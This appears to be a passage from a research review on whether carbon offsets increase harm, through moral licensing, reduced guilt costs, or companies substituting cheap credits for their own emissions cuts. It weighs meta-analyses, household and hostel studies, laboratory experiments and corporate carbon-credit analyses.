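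### When other people are watching

To compare licensing with and without observers, Rotella and colleagues sorted their experiments into three groups. A person alone at a computer counted as unobserved. Someone filling in a form in a shared room had some observation, and someone answering the experimenter directly had explicit observation. The experiments had 21,770 participants in all, and the effect grew with each step:

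| Who could see the participant's choices | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but did not watch directly | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Somebody watched directly | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 would raise the number of cheats in the earlier example from 20 to 37 in 100, a much bigger change than Many Labs 3 found. Rotella and colleagues estimated that the data from explicitly observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't. Their correction averages 36 statistical models, so it depends less on the choice between a regression and a selection model.

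They think this also explains why so many replications failed, because psychologists moved their experiments online, where nobody is watching. The average effect was 0.30 in experiments done in person and 0.07 in those done online. Donnelly and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both ran their experiments online. The two Dutch laboratory studies were done in person, but participants answered on paper at separate desks, so they too may have felt unobserved. Publication bias could produce part of the gap, though, because online experimenters can recruit more people and so are less likely to exaggerate an effect by chance.

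Rotella and colleagues point out that their estimate of 0.51 rests on 11 effects from 546 participants. With about 50 people per experiment, most of the experiments had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Publication bias usually turns up in sets of small studies with large effects. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of it here, but 11 results are too few for a sensitive test. The interval around the estimate runs from zero to 0.79. They repeated the analysis under six other sets of starting assumptions, and five still favoured licensing, with effects as low as 0.22.

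Other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap. It remained after accounting for publication status and whether the study took place online, but there were too few experiments to look at combinations of conditions.

Other evidence on audiences is mixed. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments in which the same people appeared to observe both acts and those in which a separate researcher seemed to handle each one, although the reputation account predicts a difference. In individual experiments, Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing when both acts were public and consistency when the good deed was private. Greene and Low found licensing only when the later wrong was private. This is hard to reconcile with the reputation account, because a wrong that nobody sees can't harm a reputation and so needs no licence from others.

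Being observed therefore looks like the most promising explanation of when licensing occurs, but it needs to be tested in a large experiment that randomly assigns people to do both acts with or without a witness.

### Doing good after doing harm

People often buy an offset for a harm they have already done or decided to do, and the relevant effect is then moral compensation. This effect averages 0.27 in Ferguson and colleagues' review, about the same size as the licensing effect for harmful acts. If 20 in 100 people would normally volunteer for a cause, about 28 would after behaving badly. In an older experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

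Many of the other experiments used much milder wrongs. In door-in-the-face studies, for example, the bad deed was refusing a large request for help, and the good deed was agreeing to a smaller one. People in those studies might agree because the second request looks reasonable next to the first. Failures to help led to about as much compensation as harmful acts did, though harmful acts should have led to more if people owe more after doing worse.

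After correcting for missing studies, the estimated compensation effect was between 0 and 0.12, so compensation is no better established than licensing. Researchers who repeated Sachdeva and colleagues' work found compensation only in their online study, where people who had written unflattering stories about themselves offered more to charity than the neutral group but did not run the imaginary factory's filters for longer. Across all the original and repeated studies, the compensation effect was 0.04.

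After a bad deed, people did more good but did not do less harm, though the finding about harm comes from only 18 effects and has a wide margin of error. If this compensation is real, a traveller who feels guilty about a flight may be more likely to buy an offset than to cancel the next flight.

### What the record implies for offsets

The evidence for licensing is strongest when the later act is harmful and other people know about the good deed, and offsets often meet both conditions. A company that offsets its emissions will usually tell its customers, and an engineer's colleagues may well know about her pledge. An average effect that includes studies of private good deeds and missed donations could therefore understate the risk from offsets.

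But nobody has shown that the effects of the two conditions add together. An audience could even weaken licensing for serious harm, since on the reputation account a good reputation excuses only modest lapses. The observers in these experiments were mostly strangers who had met the participant minutes earlier, although Rotella and colleagues mention one study that found licensing among friends. The engineer's colleagues have years of other evidence about her, so learning of one donation may change their opinion very little.

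Many offsets are also private. The household's electricity surcharge is a line on a bill, and few people hear about a box that a traveller ticks at the airline checkout. For such purchases, the best estimate of the licensing effect is close to zero. The risk is greater for public offsets. The 11 observed experiments are reason to take it seriously, but they can't show whether the effect is nearer 0.2 or 0.6.

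The replications closest to offsets in subject matter provide evidence against licensing. An earlier experiment had found that people who imagined behaving in an environmentally friendly way became less willing to do similar things afterwards. When Donnelly and colleagues repeated the experiment, participants became more willing. But the experiment measured willingness to do another green act, not a polluting one like taking an extra flight.

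Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions with small stakes. Ferguson and colleagues left out experiments in which the later act came in a separate session, because people might do other good or bad things in between. They also left out households and organisations. Mazar and Zhong's green shoppers cheated for cents, whereas the engineer's choices about her work affect her salary and career. A small push from a past good deed might make no difference next to incentives that large. But if people use good deeds as excuses for what they already want to do, a bigger temptation would make an excuse more useful.

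Single-session studies also don't show how long a licence lasts. If it fades within hours, an offset bought in January can't affect a decision about a flight in June. A monthly surcharge might renew the licence with every bill, at least while the household still notices the charge. An effect of 0.15 is negligible for most purposes if it occurs once, but it might not be if it recurs every month for as long as the household keeps paying.

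## How an offset lowers the guilt cost of harm

Even if a private offset has almost no licensing effect, it could still increase harm by reducing the guilt people feel about causing it. This requires no psychological mechanism other than guilt, since people tend to do more of something when its drawbacks shrink.

### The cost of one more unit

Harding and Rapson set this out in a short model. A household uses x kilowatt-hours of electricity. Each costs p in money and g in guilt, because the household minds the emissions. It keeps using electricity until the benefit of one more kilowatt-hour, written u′(x), has fallen to the full cost:

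u′(x) = p + g

If the household joins an offset scheme, it pays π on each kilowatt-hour and the guilt goes away. It now stops at

u′(x) = p + π

Each extra kilowatt-hour is worth less than the one before, so the household uses more whenever π is smaller than g. (Harding and Rapson let guilt per unit grow with use, which doesn't change the result.)

Suppose electricity costs 20 cents, the offset costs a quarter of a cent, and one more kilowatt-hour in a month is worth 80 − 0.1x cents. These households differ only in how much they mind their emissions:

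| Guilt cost per kWh | Monthly use without an offset | Monthly use with one | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 kWh | Doesn't join | None |
| 1 cent | 590 kWh | 597.5 kWh | 1.3% |
| 3 cents | 570 kWh | 597.5 kWh | 4.8% |
| 6 cents | 540 kWh | 597.5 kWh | 10.6% |

Everyone who joins an offset program ends up doing the same amount of the harmful activity, because guilt no longer affects the decision. The increase is therefore largest for the people who cared most, since they had been holding back most.

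The household with no guilt would get nothing for its money, so it wouldn't sign up, and neither would one whose guilt cost was below a quarter of a cent. In Harding and Rapson's model, a household wouldn't sign up at an offset price high enough to make it use less, which complicates their remark that such a price would reduce use. An expensive offset can cut use only among people who join for another reason, such as enjoying giving, or whose utility company enrols them by default.

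None of these households is making a mistake. They used less energy to avoid doing harm, and if the offset cancels the harm, they no longer have that reason to cut back. As long as the offset works, the extra use does no net damage, because the household pays to offset every kilowatt-hour.

The effect is narrower than licensing and should last as long as the offset does, whereas a licence may fade. It also shouldn't depend on who pays for the offset. If somebody else cancels a person's emissions, her guilt cost falls without her doing anything good or paying π.

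Harding and Rapson compare the offset to a fine at a nursery. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that lateness rose when parents were fined for collecting their children late. In the model's terms, guilt about keeping the staff waiting had deterred parents from being late. The fine replaced that guilt, and since lateness rose, the fine must have been the weaker deterrent.

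The analogy is imperfect because an offset is meant to repair the harm, whereas a fine does not give the staff their evening back. This makes the result more worrying for offsets, since it suggests that a payment can relieve guilt even when it repairs nothing. Parents may also have inferred from the small fine that lateness was not serious. A cheap offset could lead people to think the same of their emissions, and a later experiment on grocery deliveries tested for this effect.

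### Households that signed up

PG&E's customers paid 0.254 cents per kilowatt-hour to join its offset scheme, or $9.71 per short ton of carbon dioxide, on top of 12 to 34 cents per kilowatt-hour for the electricity itself. The average household in Harding and Rapson's sample paid an extra $1.35 a month, which gave it very little added financial reason to save power.

Harding and Rapson followed the electricity bills of 748 households that joined between August 2008 and November 2009, along with those of 13,449 that never did. By then PG&E had mostly stopped marketing the scheme to individual customers, so households had to seek it out, and their age, income and interests did almost nothing to predict when they joined. Harding and Rapson estimated the effect in three ways:

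- **Over the whole period after joining**, use was 0.6 percent higher than the control group's trend implied. That is too small to distinguish from zero.
- **In the month of joining**, use rose by 1.8 percent, which was only just statistically significant. Among the youngest households it rose by 6 percent.
- **Month by month**, use fell by about 4 percent in the half-year before joining, rose by about 3 percent on joining, and then stayed level for roughly six months. After that the estimates become too imprecise to be useful.

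Harding and Rapson interpret the month-by-month pattern as households trying to save power, then giving up the effort once they bought the offset. If the households would otherwise have kept cutting their electricity use, the true rebound is larger than 3 percent. But the rise also returned their use to roughly its level six months earlier. If they had just been unusually frugal and were about to return to normal anyway, the offset may have had no effect. The downward trend before the purchase could also be chance (p = 0.15).

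Harding and Rapson also assigned households false joining dates and found no rise in use after them. This makes it unlikely that their method produces rises from nothing, but it can't rule out that some households joined because they expected to use more, which they concede is possible. The weak long-run result also fits the model poorly, since guilt should stay low for as long as the household keeps paying.

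The size of the effect is at least plausible. On the demand curve in the example above, a 1.8 percent rise implies that households felt a guilt cost of about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour before they joined, or around $50 a ton, which is five times the price of the offset. That would be high for the average Californian, but only about one PG&E customer in 200 joined, and they were presumably among the most concerned.

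German households that switched to a green electricity tariff, under which the supplier matches their use with renewable power, then used about 7.7 percent more electricity, excluding the effect of price changes. The increase lasted at least four years. The estimate comes from meter readings of a large green supplier's customers and compares households that switched with others that were on a green tariff throughout. The guilt-cost model predicts a lasting increase, though households may also have bought more appliances.

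Selection bias could be worse here than in California. A household that has just bought an electric car has a good reason to shop for a new tariff, and its electricity use would rise whichever one it chose. If green tariffs do increase use, the household may feel that its extra electricity is clean when it has added to fossil generation in Germany. Most of the power sold under German green tariffs comes from abroad, much of it from Norwegian hydropower plants that would presumably run anyway.

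*Behavioral Sources of the Demand for Carbon Offsets* (Kuhn and Uler, 2018) summarises earlier American studies of green electricity that support the idea that guilt matters. Kotchen and Moore found that people who had not been limiting their electricity use cut it after they began paying a premium for green power, as one would expect from a higher price. People who had already been limiting their use did not cut it further, perhaps because relief from guilt cancelled out the effect of the higher price.

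Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh found that households buying the minimum amount of green power raised their electricity use by 2.5 percent, while those buying more did not change their use. This fits poorly with the model, in which a larger purchase should remove more guilt. It looks more like people treating a token payment as enough to excuse them. Even so, the minimum buyers' extra use was too small to cancel the benefit of their green power.

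Ableitner, Kupfer and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Conservation with Green IS*, show how strongly households can self-select into offsetting. They gave 637 Dutch households a meter that recorded the energy used in each shower, and invited half of them to offset their showers for about 3 or 6 cents per shower. Only 14 percent accepted. These households cared more about the environment than those that declined, and used less energy per shower from the start. They also used less later on, even without feedback from the meter.

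Offsets may make people frugal, but frugal people may also like offsets more, and the surcharge gave those who chose them a reason to take shorter showers. Ableitner and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they began measuring only after households had made their choice. They recommend that future studies measure before offering the offset.

### A hostel that paid for its guests' showers

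*The behavioral response to a corporate carbon offset program* (Günther, Staake and colleagues, 2020) reports an eight-week randomised trial in a German youth hostel, a design that avoids the problem of selection. Only some guests were told that the hostel was offsetting emissions. Some guests in each group also had a display showing their resource use as they showered. Across 9,999 showers, resource use was between 5.4 and 15.5 percent higher with the offset announcement than in the control group, which had neither the announcement nor the display.

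This is the best evidence for the guilt-cost route, partly because of the random assignment. The guests didn't buy the offset, so they had no good deed of their own to license a longer shower. They also didn't choose to join a scheme, so the result can't come from people joining because they planned to shower for longer. They paid nothing for each extra litre (p and π were both zero), which left guilt, and perhaps boredom, as their only reasons to turn off the tap. Under those conditions, even a small guilt cost can have a large effect on how long people shower.

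For the same reason, the result may not carry over to settings where people pay for what they use. A household with an electricity bill, or a traveller buying a plane ticket, has a strong financial reason to hold back, which an offset doesn't remove. The trial also covered only one habit in one hostel, where guests stay for a few nights, so it can't show whether the effect would last for people who live with an offset for years.

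Guests who had both the offset announcement and the display used no more than the control group. Günther and colleagues suggest that organisations can counteract the rebound by making people's own use visible to them. But this comparison doesn't show why the rise disappeared, because such displays cut use on their own. In the Dutch trial, households with live feedback used about 20 percent less per shower than those without it. The display may have stopped the announcement from weakening people's restraint, or it may have cut everyone's use enough to hide that effect. The difference matters to anyone hoping to use feedback elsewhere.

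Feedback also suits showers unusually well because people have little idea how much hot water they use, and a display shows them something new that they can act on within seconds. A traveller already knows that she is taking a flight. Learning how much carbon it emits gives her little reason to stay at home if she believes that the offset has cancelled those emissions.

### Experiments that change the harm itself

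Experimenters can vary how much harm a choice does, although they can't randomly assign people to feel guilty about their electricity. Mathex, Ibanez and Préget (2025), in *Behavioral rebound effect and moral compensation*, did this online with 1,622 people in France. Each participant had €10 to divide between themselves and South Pole, a company that funds carbon-reduction projects. Every euro they kept also reduced the experimenters' own donation to South Pole, by €1 for half the participants and by 50 cents for the others. One participant in ten received the money they had chosen to keep.

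Participants in the control groups gave €6.21 when keeping a euro did more damage and €5.91 when it did less. The 2023 working paper *Distinguishing economic and moral compensation in the rebound effect* uses this difference to calculate a rebound. If people had not changed their behaviour, halving the damage would have raised their average net contribution to South Pole from €2.42 to €4.31. It rose only to €3.87, so the change in behaviour cancelled about 23 percent of the potential gain.

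Keeping a euro was worth exactly one euro in both groups, but the harm attached to it differed, so this result belongs under the guilt cost, although Mathex and colleagues call it the economic part of the rebound. People in the lower-damage group may also have given less because giving achieved less. Each euro given up left South Pole €2 better off in the high-damage group and €1.50 better off in the other. The experiment can't distinguish people who want to avoid doing harm from people who want their gift to achieve more, and most real offsets raise the same difficulty.

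The experiment also tested for licensing and found none. Before the choice, some participants read a text asking them to imagine that they had cut their carbon footprint. This improved their mood, which averaged 79 out of 100, against 59 after a neutral text. But they gave slightly more than the control group (€6.24 against €6.06), although licensing predicts they would give less. The gap was wider among participants with strong environmental attitudes (€7.02 against €6.53), a pattern called moral consistency.

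People who imagined that they had not done enough for the climate felt worse and gave €6.56. This effect, called moral compensation, also came mainly from participants with strong environmental attitudes. The working paper suggests using it to counteract rebounds. Such a campaign would have to make people feel guilty about their emissions while offset sellers were offering to relieve that guilt.

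Asking people to imagine a good deed is a weak test of licensing. In *A behavioral rebound effect*, Dorner (2019) had participants do real work in a laboratory. They too made less effort for the environment once the damage per unit fell, and Dorner also found signs of licensing when the improvement in technology depended on the participants' own choices. Averages may also hide some licensing. In an experiment by Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2025), in *Take the good with the bad, and the bad with the good?*, only half the participants balanced one act against another, and those who cared most about the environment did so more often. This is in tension with the consistency that Mathex and colleagues found in similar people.

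These designs reduce the harm before it happens, whereas most offsets repair it afterwards. *Making Up for Harming Others* (Stehr and Werner, 2023) came closer to a typical offset and used a harm to a real person. Buyers in the laboratory could purchase an imaginary good worth 100 points at a random price between 1 and 100. If they did, another participant had to stay after the session and drag 240 on-screen sliders into position before being paid. Buyers played twelve rounds like this. In twelve more, they could spend up to 30 points after a purchase to reduce the other person's work, and spending all 30 removed it entirely.

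When each buyer faced a single victim, the chance to make amends tended to increase buying, as the guilt-cost model predicts. Total harm still fell by 13 to 18 percent across the treatments, because the repairs removed more harm than the extra purchases added. Victims were still left with 64 to 79 percent of the work they would have faced if everyone had always bought and never repaired anything, and some buyers never paid to make amends. At any price below 70 points, a buyer could have bought the good, removed all of the work and still gained points overall.

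Kuhn and Uler found no such increase in a laboratory market. Each trade damaged all participants equally, and after trading they could pay to undo some of the damage. Neither this option nor its price changed how much they traded. They seem to have ignored the damage while trading and thought about it only when the offsets came up. If so, they felt no guilt cost when deciding how much to trade, and the offset had none to remove. The same may be true of a traveller who first hears about carbon on the airline's payment page, after choosing a flight.

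Green options that people see before they decide may have more effect. In *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio (2026) asked 75 people to choose repeatedly between walking and taking a car for imaginary trips of half a mile to two miles. Adding a greener car, marked with a leaf, made people more likely to ride. When the green option also came with a description of the carbon saved or a comparison with other users, riding increased only on the longer trips, and a version that awarded points had no detectable effect. Participants' comments suggest that the green car became an excuse once the walk felt like an effort. But the trips were imaginary, and each person saw every version, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

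A greener choice doesn't always lead to heavier use. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large AI model and a smaller one that used less energy. Those who chose the small model used it about as much as the others used the large one. They were also less satisfied with it, which could have discouraged extra use and hidden a rebound.

### What offset buyers respond to

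The guilt-cost model assumes that people care about the harm they cause and are relieved when an offset cancels it. Rodemeier (2025), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, tested what buyers value in an experiment with 255,376 customers of a German online supermarket. At the basket page, most customers could add an offset to their order. The standard one cost 24 cents and covered 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the average for a delivery. Other customers saw a lower price or a larger amount of carbon. The supermarket paid the difference, and told some customers that it was doing so. These are the shares of buyers who added the offset:

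| Offer | Not told that the supermarket contributed | Told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 kg for 24 cents | 13.5% | |
| 2.4 kg for 12 cents | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 2.4 kg for 6 cents | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.8 kg for 24 cents | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| 9.6 kg for 24 cents | 13.3% | 16.4% |

Customers who didn't know about the supermarket's contribution responded to the price but not when the amount of carbon offset quadrupled, so Rodemeier estimates that they were willing to pay nothing for the carbon. Among customers who knew, the estimate was €16 a tonne. In a survey, customers of the same shop had said they would pay €238 a tonne. Rodemeier attributes much of the demand to warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving regardless of what the gift achieves.

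If so, a bad offset would sell as well as a good one, and might relieve as much guilt. This is consistent with the behavior of the American households that bought the minimum amount of green power and then used more electricity. But we would also expect a customer who only wants to cancel her own emissions to be indifferent to offsetting extra carbon, because the standard offset already covered an average delivery. Distinguishing her from someone who merely enjoys giving would have required an offset that covered only half a delivery, which the supermarket didn't sell.

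Other results suggest that some of the indifference came from confusion. Customers who came back and saw different amounts of carbon began to respond to them, although the effect was borderline significant (p = 0.054). Rodemeier also asked buyers after their purchase how much damage an uncompensated delivery does, to see whether a cheap offset made the harm look small, as the nursery's fine may have done. Buyers who had seen cheaper offsets tended to rate the damage lower, but the differences were small and noisy.

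The experiment also included a control group that never saw an offset, which allows a rough test of rebound. About 33 percent of customers placed an order whether or not the supermarket offered them the standard offset. Because the offer appeared only after customers had filled their baskets, the result applies more to offsets at the checkout than to a shop that advertises carbon-neutral delivery on its front page.

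Rodemeier's figures also suggest how large a rebound to expect from ordinary customers. If €16 a tonne measured their guilt, it would come to a little over 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a PG&E household. Replacing that guilt with a quarter-cent offset would raise electricity use by about 0.3 percent on the demand curve used earlier. A rise of several percent would require people to mind their emissions much more than this, or guilt to be nearly the only deterrent, as with the hostel's showers.

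## Whether organisations that compensate for harm go on to cause more

The online supermarket's customers seem to have felt little guilt about the emissions from a delivery. A company can't feel guilt, though its managers may. Its restraints are mostly its budgets, its public targets, and its reputation with investors, customers and regulators, and an offset could weaken any of them. The evidence comes mainly from companies that buy carbon credits.

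### Why credits might replace a company's own cuts

The simplest reason a company may emit more when it can buy credits is that they can be cheaper than cutting its own emissions. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes a year and has promised to bring its net emissions (its own emissions minus the credits it uses) down to 60,000. It can cut 5,000 tonnes for less than $4 each, and every further cut costs more. If credits cost $4, it will make those cuts and buy credits for the other 35,000 tonnes. Without credits, it would have to cut all 40,000 tonnes itself. In a January 2026 draft of their paper, Panizza and colleagues give the general rule that a company with a net target cuts its own emissions until the next tonne would cost as much as a credit.

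If every credit works, total emissions are the same with or without the offset. The rebound is 100 percent, because the 35,000 credits only replace cuts the company would otherwise have made. If half the credits don't reduce emissions, the total is 17,500 tonnes higher than it would have been without the offset.

Actual credit prices give companies a financial reason to buy offsets instead of cutting their own emissions. Kim, Li and Wu (2025), in *Carbon Offsets*, matched credits to the listed companies that used them and found that 70 percent of the credits cost less than $4. Cutting a tonne of emissions in-house cost, on average, forty times as much as the average credit.

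Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, describe a target effect, in which credits count towards a company's emission targets. They found that the oil and gas companies Shell, Eni and Inpex all allowed this. They also describe an investment effect, in which money spent on credits comes out of the same fixed budget as in-house measures. In 2020 Delta Air Lines committed $1 billion over ten years to cover both, and after three years it had spent $284 million on credits. If Delta spent the budget evenly, at $100 million a year, that left $16 million for in-house measures over those three years.

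Both effects depend on the company having the same target or budget without credits. Lauer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation?*, a review by the German Öko-Institut, point out that some companies may set a target only because credits can count towards it. If the company in the example would otherwise have promised nothing, the credits lead it to cut 5,000 tonnes and pay for 35,000 more elsewhere, and total harm falls. The price of credits then works like a small voluntary carbon tax, though at $4 a tonne it encourages only the cheapest cuts. Access to credits might also lead a company to set a more ambitious target, which could raise or lower its own cuts.

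Lauer and colleagues approached 25 companies and interviewed six, three of which were intermediaries in the credit market. Some companies had a single climate budget, while others budgeted for credits separately. Some set targets that only in-house cuts could meet, which leaves less room for credits to displace those cuts.

Offsetting may also lead companies to cause more harm by relieving outside pressure on them. At the end of 2018 Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental and social performance, changed its scoring method, which moved companies an average of 20 percentiles within their industry rankings even though the companies had not changed. Kim and colleagues followed the ones that dropped. Where cutting emissions was expensive, the average downgraded company offset an additional 41 to 57 percent of its direct emissions. Where it was cheaper, downgraded companies tended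 to cut their emissions instead. Companies whose boards did not oversee environmental and social matters also bought more credits, but did not become more likely to choose good ones.

Cheap credits seem to have relieved the pressure on downgraded companies. Those that relied on low-quality credits later regained ratings and institutional investors, much as companies that cut their own emissions did. Companies that did neither showed no such recovery. If investors reward a $4 credit about as well as a cut that costs many times more, a company has little reason to make the cut. However, this experiment shows how companies choose between two responses to a bad rating, not that the credit buyers would have cut their emissions if credits hadn't existed.

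Finally, managers or staff might feel that the company has done its part and stop looking for further ways to reduce harm. Only this channel is moral licensing in the psychological sense. Panizza and colleagues use the term for their own mechanism, but the company in their model simply minimises its costs.

### Companies that stopped buying credits

In January 2023 *The Guardian*, *Die Zeit* and the investigative outlet SourceMaterial published a joint investigation alleging severe weaknesses in rainforest credits. The average price of a credit fell by about $2 from nearly $10, and use of credits stopped growing. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Panizza and colleagues compare companies that then gave up offsetting with those that carried on.

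The study covered companies that had used credits in 2022 and counted those that used none from February 2023 onwards as having quit. It compared the two groups' self-reported emissions from 2017 to 2024, adjusting for differences in revenue, assets, profitability and debt. Because the method compares changes in emissions, it removes the effects of permanent differences between companies and of events that affected every company in the same year.

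Companies report emissions in three scopes. Scope 1 covers their own sites and vehicles, Scope 2 the energy they buy, and Scope 3 everything else, such as suppliers and the use of their products. These are the changes relative to companies that kept buying:

| Group | Emissions | Relative change | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quit entirely | Scope 1 | −19% | Yes |
| Quit entirely | Scope 2 | −16% | No |
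| Quit entirely | Scope 3 | +16% | No |
| Quit entirely | Total | 0% | No |
| Bought at least 70% less but didn't quit | Scope 1 | −8% | No |

The Scope 1 result changed little when Panizza and colleagues varied the date by which a company had to have stopped using credits. It also held when they relied only on the public registries of used credits to identify which companies had stopped. When they used only companies' own disclosures about their credits, the estimate was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

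The January draft, which measured emissions per unit of revenue, reported smaller figures. Quitters cut Scope 1 emissions by 12.7 percent more than companies that continued. When Panizza and colleagues subtracted every credit from the buyers' emissions, as if each had cancelled a tonne, a gap of 7.4 percent remained, which was only borderline significant. If real, that gap would mean that offsetting backfires even when the credits are perfect. But the calculation lost about 1,500 of its 129,000 company-years, presumably those in which credits covered all of a company's direct emissions, since the method can't handle zero or negative values. These would include some of the heaviest users of credits.

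The July version leaves this calculation out. It also uses emissions figures that companies disclosed themselves, instead of a dataset that included estimates, so its 19 percent is the better number.

Total emissions matter most for the climate, and they didn't change. Scope 3 emissions are by far the largest part of the total and the hardest to measure, so a real fall in Scope 1 could easily be too small to detect in the total. But a company can also lower its Scope 1 emissions by selling a polluting plant or hiring contractors to run its lorries, which shifts the emissions into Scope 3 without reducing them. The Scope 3 estimate is too imprecise to show whether this happened.

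#### Why quitting isn't random

The companies chose whether to quit, and their reasons may also have affected their emissions. The airline easyJet, which Panizza and colleagues give as an example of a company that left the market, announced its decision in September 2022, four months before the investigation. It said it would instead put its resources into newer aircraft, more efficient operations and cleaner fuel. Because quitting was part of the same plan as cutting emissions, a later fall in easyJet's emissions wouldn't show that quitting caused it. But the airline may have been able to pursue the plan only because it had stopped paying for credits. Stolz and Probst favour this reading and count easyJet as a case of the investment effect.

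Before 2023 the two groups' emissions had moved in parallel, so the quitters weren't already reducing theirs faster. They could still have begun a new plan to cut emissions around the time they quit.

Panizza and colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that pushes some companies to quit for reasons unrelated to their plans. The scandal lowered the prices of some types of credit much more than others, so companies that happened to hold the worst-hit types had a stronger reason to quit. Among the more exposed half of companies, 21 percent quit, compared with 13 percent of the less exposed half. The two halves were similar beforehand in size, profitability and emissions. If exposure affects emissions only by making companies quit, any difference in later emissions between the halves must come from the extra quitting.

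This method gives a much larger effect than the 19 percent estimate. Quitting cut Scope 1 emissions by about 71 percent, or about 59 percent after Panizza and colleagues limited the influence of companies with extreme changes. They give several reasons for the difference. In particular, the method measures the effect on companies that quit because of the scandal, which may have relied on cheap credits more than other quitters did.

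A cut of 59 percent within two years is hard to believe for a typical company, and the method could have inflated it. The two halves differed in quitting by only about 8 percentage points, so a difference of roughly 7 percent in their emissions is enough to produce the estimate. Any error in that difference is magnified just as much. If the bad publicity led exposed companies to cut their emissions by 2 percent whether or not they quit, perhaps because customers started asking questions, the method would attribute a cut of more than 20 percent to quitting. The two halves could have faced different pressure after the scandal even if they were similar before it.

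Splitting the sample by industry doesn't settle the matter. In the July version, the effect appears in industries where companies can cut emissions fairly easily, as the price explanation predicts, but the estimate for industries where cuts are difficult, such as aviation and steel, is too imprecise to use. In the January draft, the estimated drop was larger in those industries.

The amounts involved raise a further doubt. The median company that gave up credits used 1,257 of them in 2022 and emitted 38,100 tonnes directly. A 19 percent cut would be about 7,200 tonnes, nearly six times the number of credits, though this comparison is rough because the two medians may belong to different companies. A company that had used credits as a cheap substitute for cutting emissions would need to cut only 1,257 tonnes to replace them. At around $10 each, the credits cost about $12,500 a year, and the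 median company had revenue of $6 billion, so the money it saved can't have paid for much.

Much of the gap seems more likely to reflect companies that had already decided to change their approach to climate than an effect of credits. If credits did cause the whole gap, the rebound was nearly 600 percent, and the most likely explanation would be relief from outside pressure. A "carbon neutral" label that covers a company's offices might quiet critics of its factories, who would return if the company lost the label. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is probably well below 19 percent, and the evidence doesn't rule out zero.

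### Buyers compared with companies that never bought

Stolz and Probst studied 89 multinationals in oil and gas, car manufacturing and aviation, which together accounted for 24 percent of all the credits that companies retired (used, so that nobody else could claim them) in 2022. After allowing for revenue, industry and region, they found no significant relationship between the number of credits a company retired and the change in its Scope 1 emissions over roughly the previous five years. Companies that used more credits did not have more or less ambitious climate targets either.

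Most companies may spend too little on credits for offsetting to affect how much they emit. The five largest users spent, on average, about 1 percent as much on credits as on capital investment. The European companies that used the most credits spent about twenty times as much on legally required permits as on credits. EasyJet offset 78 percent of its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions and Delta 44 percent, but the next highest, Lufthansa, offset only 1.5 percent. Many airlines and oil companies also pass the cost on to customers by selling offsets at checkout or fuel with credits included.

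This is a good reason to doubt that credits crowd out investment at most companies. It has less bearing on relief from outside pressure, since a cheap credit that satisfies critics could matter much more than its price suggests. The emissions analysis also covered only 78 companies, too few to detect a modest effect. It left out Inpex, whose Scope 1 emissions had risen by 1,085 percent. Stolz and Probst report that no other company's inclusion substantially changed the results. Excluding Inpex was reasonable, since a rise that large presumably came from new gas production, but the results shouldn't depend on whether one company is included.

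Studies from the carbon-credit industry have found that companies that buy credits cut their emissions more than those that don't. MSCI's *Corporate Emissions Performance and the Use of Carbon Credits* (2024) reports that companies using a "material" amount of credits were more likely than non-users to have cut their Scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2017 and 2022. In a sample of 2,665 companies, Lauer and colleagues found that the median user cut emissions by 3.6 percent a year and the median non-user by 1.5 percent. An earlier study of over 4,000 companies, which MSCI now publishes as its own, found cuts of about 6 percent for users and 3 percent for non-users. Sylvera, a carbon-credit rating company, found cuts of 6.2 percent for users and 3.4 percent for non-users among 102 large companies.

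MSCI is wrong to conclude that its findings contradict the idea that companies use credits as an alternative to cutting emissions, because buyers may differ from non-buyers in ways that would have led them to cut faster anyway. Companies that buy credits tend to have more environmental staff, stronger climate commitments and more pressure from investors. Many are in industries where cuts are easier. Kim and colleagues found that service and financial companies offset nearly all of their modest direct emissions, while oil and gas, utilities and transport companies offset almost none. In MSCI's study, the difference between buyers and non-buyers was significant only in some industries.

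Some of the reported cuts may not be real reductions. A company can lower its reported Scope 2 emissions by buying certificates for renewable electricity, whatever power it uses. Lauer and colleagues suspect that companies used to buying certificates are also more likely to buy credits, which would make credit buyers look better in Sylvera's data. The pandemic also cut airlines' emissions in 2020 and 2021, and the gap Sylvera found shrinks when airlines are excluded.

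Other differences make buyers look worse than they are. Companies that find it expensive to cut emissions are more likely to buy credits, as the ratings experiment showed, and they would have cut slowly anyway. A company that is already cutting quickly has fewer emissions left to offset, so it buys fewer credits, which would make it look as though credits slow companies down. Biases in opposite directions could also cancel out and hide a real effect, so a null result like Stolz and Probst's doesn't rule one out.

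Following the same companies over time controls for constant differences between them, but not for a change of management or a new climate target. A climate target can lead a company both to cut emissions and to buy credits, which is a reason to compare only companies with similar targets. But if a company set its target because credits were available, this comparison would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Lauer and colleagues concluded that no study had settled whether credits replace or encourage a company's own emissions cuts, though they wrote before Panizza and colleagues released their results.

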